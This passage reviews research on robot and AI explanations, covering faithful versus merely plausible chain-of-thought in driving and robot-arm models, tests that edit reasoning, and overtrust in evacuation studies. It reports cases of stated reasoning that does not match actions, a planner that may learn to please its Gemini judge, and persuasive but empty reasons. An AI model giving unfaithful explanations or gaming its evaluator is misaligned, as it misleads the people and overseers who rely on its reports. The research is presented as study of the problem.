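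A request that suits one audience can fail with another. Ekpo and colleagues also had two programs choose the most promising human-written request for each of eight situations. One program looked only at how much task information a request contained. Its choices worked for informed helpers 87.5% of the time but for uninformed ones only 25% of the time. The other program estimated how likely people in general were to succeed, and its choices worked 62.5% of the time for both groups. Eight situations are too few to rank the programs, but the pattern suggests that a robot should find out who is helping before it words its request. A technician may need only the name of a part, while a passing visitor needs to know that it is the blue, ring-shaped one.

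## Whether explanations are true and whether trust is deserved

Someone who carries out a robot's request for help soon finds out whether it made sense, for example by seeing whether the blue ring fits. A robot's reason for its own decision is harder to check. If a delivery robot tells a nurse that it went through the basement because the lift was out of order, she can check the lift, but she can't see whether the fault affected the robot's choice.

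### Clear, faithful and useful explanations

An explanation can be easy to follow, be faithful, and support calibrated trust, but none of these properties guarantees the others. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision. An explanation supports calibrated trust if it leads people to rely on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Suppose the robot took the basement route because most trips in its training data went that way. "The lift was out of order" would be easy to follow but unfaithful. A printout of every calculation in the robot's software would be faithful, but nobody on the ward could follow it. "I am 60% sure this is the quickest route" gives no reason for the choice, but it may be what the nurse most needs to hear when she decides whether to wait.

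A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the world. If a robot stops because it mistakes a shadow for a step, "I detected a step" faithfully explains why it stopped, even though there was no step. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, which concerns AI models that answer questions about pictures. They call reasoning behaviourally faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and perceptually faithful if it matches the picture. In one example, a model's reasoning fitted its answer but not the picture. It reasoned that a bicycle was yellow and answered "yellow", apparently because a yellow bus stood nearby.

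### Robots that write out their reasoning

A robot that uses model reconciliation chooses its plan based on a list of facts, so it can report facts that affected the choice. Many newer robots have no such list. Some use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models first write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, such as "the cup is behind the bowl, so move the bowl first". This passage then becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the movement.

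This text may not be the robot's actual reason for moving, because nothing forces the model to use it. The images and the instruction also feed into the movement directly, so the network may choose the movement from them alone and write text that merely sounds right. Training can make this worse if developers reward only good movements, since true reasoning then earns no extra reward.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that when a model has to write out its reasoning before choosing an action, the reasoning strongly influences the action, and this can make stronger models perform worse. It describes an alternative in which the model chooses the action first and then writes an explanation. Because the explanation comes after the choice, errors in it can't affect the action, but it also can't be what produced the action. The explanation may still name the real cause, but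 someone would have to check that separately.

### Training a driving model for faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model selects its action. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a model that plans a car's path. One had learned from annotated examples, and the other had also been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in 200 scenes and whether it fitted each scene. The version with extra training often predicted a more accurate path even when its reasoning was the same or worse, so better driving was poor evidence of better reasoning.

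The researchers then trained a planner of their own. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, such as "yield", before it produces a path. A checking model named Pinocchio judges whether five links are consistent:

- the scene and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

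Pinocchio learned to do this from examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four people labelled 100 examples as a check, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the link. Reinforcement learning rewarded the planner for consistent links and for paths close to an expert driver's.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all the links were consistent in 61.4% of the planner's answers, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for its path. However, the first planner's average path error was about 4% larger. To test rare dangers, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. That difference could easily be chance, and every planner failed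 in more than nine scenes out of ten. In one failure, the planner rewarded only for its path wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a planner can write a perfectly consistent account but compute its path in some other way. Gemini also both labelled the training examples and judged the results, so the planner may have learned partly to produce outputs that Gemini judges favourably.

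### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

Researchers can get stronger evidence that a stated reason produces an action by changing the reason and checking whether the action changes to match. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, a tester can remove the tree from the picture and see whether the car still changes lanes. The tester can also leave the picture unchanged and rewrite the model's written reasoning before it acts.

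In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of two models, one of which was Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, Alpamayo's car was about to turn left, and the model's reasoning cited a green light that applied only to traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted reasoning about the yellow left-turn arrow, the car slowed to a stop. They also built a program that detects when reasoning is going wrong and steers it while the model is still writing. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, although the fall across all 888 drives was small and not statistically significant.

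The other model, DeepThinkVLA, controls a simulated robot arm. Steering raised the accuracy of its statements about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm still completed about 78% of its tasks. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning in 100 tasks:

| Reasoning supplied to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Its own, with the action reversed ("release" for "grasp") | 91% |
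| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The edits changed 19% to 27% of the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the text called for. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way 9% of the time and the opposite way 15% of the time. The rest of the time it hardly moved, perhaps in some cases because the arm had not yet reached the object.

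Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a much larger effect in the same model. When they gave it instructions that named the wrong object, supplying the reasoning it would have written for the right instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success. All ten of their tasks took place in one scene, so the model could identify the task only from words, whereas Karnik and colleagues had left the correct instruction in place. Together, the results suggest that DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning can determine which object the arm reaches for without determining when the gripper closes, so the same passage can be faithful about the goal but not about the next movement.

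In language models that act through software, too, written reasoning strongly influences the choice of action but does not always determine it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this by combining the situation from one decision with most of the reasoning from another. The model's preferred action followed the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs.

A hospital can't run such tests on every delivery. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking each stated intention against the logs of what the system did and observed, and flagging any discrepancy. A delivery robot's log would show whether the robot had received any information about the lift before it chose the basement. If it had not, the broken lift cannot have been its reason.

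### When people follow a robot that is wrong

People may rely on a robot more than its abilities justify, which researchers call overtrust. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known demonstration. Volunteers followed a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit that people had used to come in. All 26 participants in the main comparison followed the robot, though half had seen it perform badly minutes before.

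Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the experiment recruited 42 people. Some followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down. People questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then a few headed for a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. They also considered that people may have guessed the danger was not real, or followed the robot out of politeness, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

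That robot had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side but gave no reasons. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested what reasons add. In a computer simulation, 240 people met a robot that had just led them on a roundabout route. An emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. Its message varied:

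| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" gives people no new information, and the rise from 12% to 25% was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that empty reasons persuade. The result for the most persuasive message is more troubling. The two exits were equally far away, so the robot's claim gave people no good reason to prefer its exit, and they could not check it.

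### What persuasion can cost

Suppose a search robot makes 100 recommendations to a rescue crew, of which 80 are right. Rejecting a right one costs 1, for the delay, and following a wrong one costs 3. The crew's decisions with and without persuasive explanations might look like this:

| | No explanations | Persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
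| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 77 |
| Cost of rejecting right ones | 20 | 4 |
| Cost of following wrong ones | 30 | 57 |
| Total loss | 50 | 61 |

The explanations increase both the number of correct decisions and the loss. Without explanations, the crew follows 75% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so it can partly tell them apart. With explanations, it follows 95% of both, and would do slightly better to obey the robot every time, for a loss of 60.

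If following a wrong recommendation causes a loss of *k*, the total losses are 20 + 10*k* without explanations and 4 + 19*k* with them. Persuasive explanations therefore reduce the total loss only if *k* is below 16/9, or about 1.8. The loss might be that small if the wrong recommendation leads to a short detour, but not if it leads under an unstable ceiling.

An explanation that helped the crew tell good advice from bad would do far more. If the crew followed 76 right recommendations but only 4 wrong ones, the loss would fall to 16. For a single recommendation with probability *p* of being right, the expected loss is *p* if the crew rejects it and 3(1 − *p*) if the crew follows it. The crew should follow it when *p* is above 75%, so an honest statement of confidence can be enough to calibrate its trust.

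### Explanations that improve decisions

An early experiment found a benefit of this kind. For Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, 140 people searched simulated buildings after a scout robot had judged whether each was safe. Protective gear prevented fatal injuries but took time to put on. Some people had a robot that was always right, and others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. The robot gave only its verdict, or added either its confidence or what its sensors had detected. These are the results for the faulty robot:

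| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |

The explanations significantly increased correct decisions but not the share of recommendations people followed, so they probably mainly helped people choose which ones to follow. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that people could learn a rule such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75%. Explanations made no significant difference with the perfect robot.

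Explanations raised trust in the faulty robot almost to the level of trust in the perfect one, so a trust questionnaire alone would hardly have distinguished them. People who saw only confidence figures could use the robot well and also felt they understood how it made decisions. But they had no information that the camera was at fault, so they could not have told a technician what to repair.

The explanation that raises trust most may leave out what matters most to the robot's success. For *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues built a robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps. It used a planner for the sequence of steps and a model of the forces on its gripper. The researchers showed 150 people one successful attempt and one failure. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw the planned steps, the forces, both, or a written summary at the end.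 Showing the steps raised trust and helped people predict the robot's next action in a new video, while showing the forces alone did neither. Yet on the bottle with the most complex lock, the force model worked better than the planner. The written summary improved people's predictions without raising their trust, which is not a flaw, since they had just seen the robot fail one of its two attempts.

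*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends that researchers combine a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people follow the robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) found in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* that an explanation's effect on trust faded over repeated trials, and that people's survey answers did not reflect changes that showed in their behaviour. To judge whether people's trust matches the robot's reliability, researchers must also record whether the robot was right each time.

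### Enough trust for the task

Newer systems try to estimate trust while people work. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tracked people's movements as a robot arm helped them pour chemicals. A program used this data and the arm's own motion to predict, with 84% accuracy, which of two arm movements a person would trust more. An arm could use such predictions to adjust its speed and distance without interrupting work for a questionnaire. But the predictions only indicate which movement a worker prefers, and a worker may well prefer the smoother movement of an arm with an unreliable grip.

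Webb and Hunt (2026) propose in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that teams aim for sufficient trust rather than as much as possible. The amount needed changes during a mission. A slow robot mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians should hand more control to a person. When trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it or give people more control, which reduces the trust the task requires. When trust is too high, a warning that the task may exceed the robot's abilities can lower it.

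Nobody has yet tested Webb and Hunt's outline as a whole. Its most useful idea is that low trust is not always a problem to fix. If a robot is right only half the time, its crew is right to doubt it, and the robot should be given fewer decisions. A team can apply this idea only if it knows how often the robot is right, which it cannot learn by measuring people's trust.

### Whether a simple explanation may be partly untrue

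A complete account of how a large neural network chose a movement would be too long for anyone to follow, so every usable explanation leaves something out. An incomplete explanation can still be true. The robot that tells the nurse about the locked door and the broken lift, but not about its battery, has said nothing false. The dispute is about explanations that replace the real cause with a simpler one.

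A robot arm might stop when a neural network's estimate of risk gets too high, with the estimate depending on the worker's speed, the angle of the hand and the lighting. The arm tells workers, "I stop when your hand comes within 30 centimetres." This rule predicts what the arm does in nearly every case, although the arm doesn't use it to decide. A worker can remember the rule and act on it, which nobody could do with the network's calculations. Brevity also helped in a second experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, where a long explanation added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation and persuaded no more people than a short one.

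Edmonds and colleagues argue that designers should combine components that earn trust with components that perform well, because one component need not do both. In their robot, the planner did help choose the movements, so the display of its steps was incomplete but not false. But the same argument could justify adding a component whose only function was to produce reassuring explanations.

The main objection is that a false rule fails without warning. If poor light lowers the network's estimate of risk, a worker who trusts the 30-centimetre rule may leave a hand where the arm will not stop for it. Foutter and colleagues expect faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, where a convenient substitute is most likely to fail. A false reason can also send a technician to the wrong part. If it appeals to people regardless of the facts, it will persuade them just as well when the robot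 is wrong, as in the worked case.

The objection seems stronger, because designers can usually keep an explanation short without making it false. The arm could say, "I usually stop when your hand comes within 30 centimetres, but don't rely on that in poor light." The worker gets a rule that is easy to remember and the one exception that could cause an injury.
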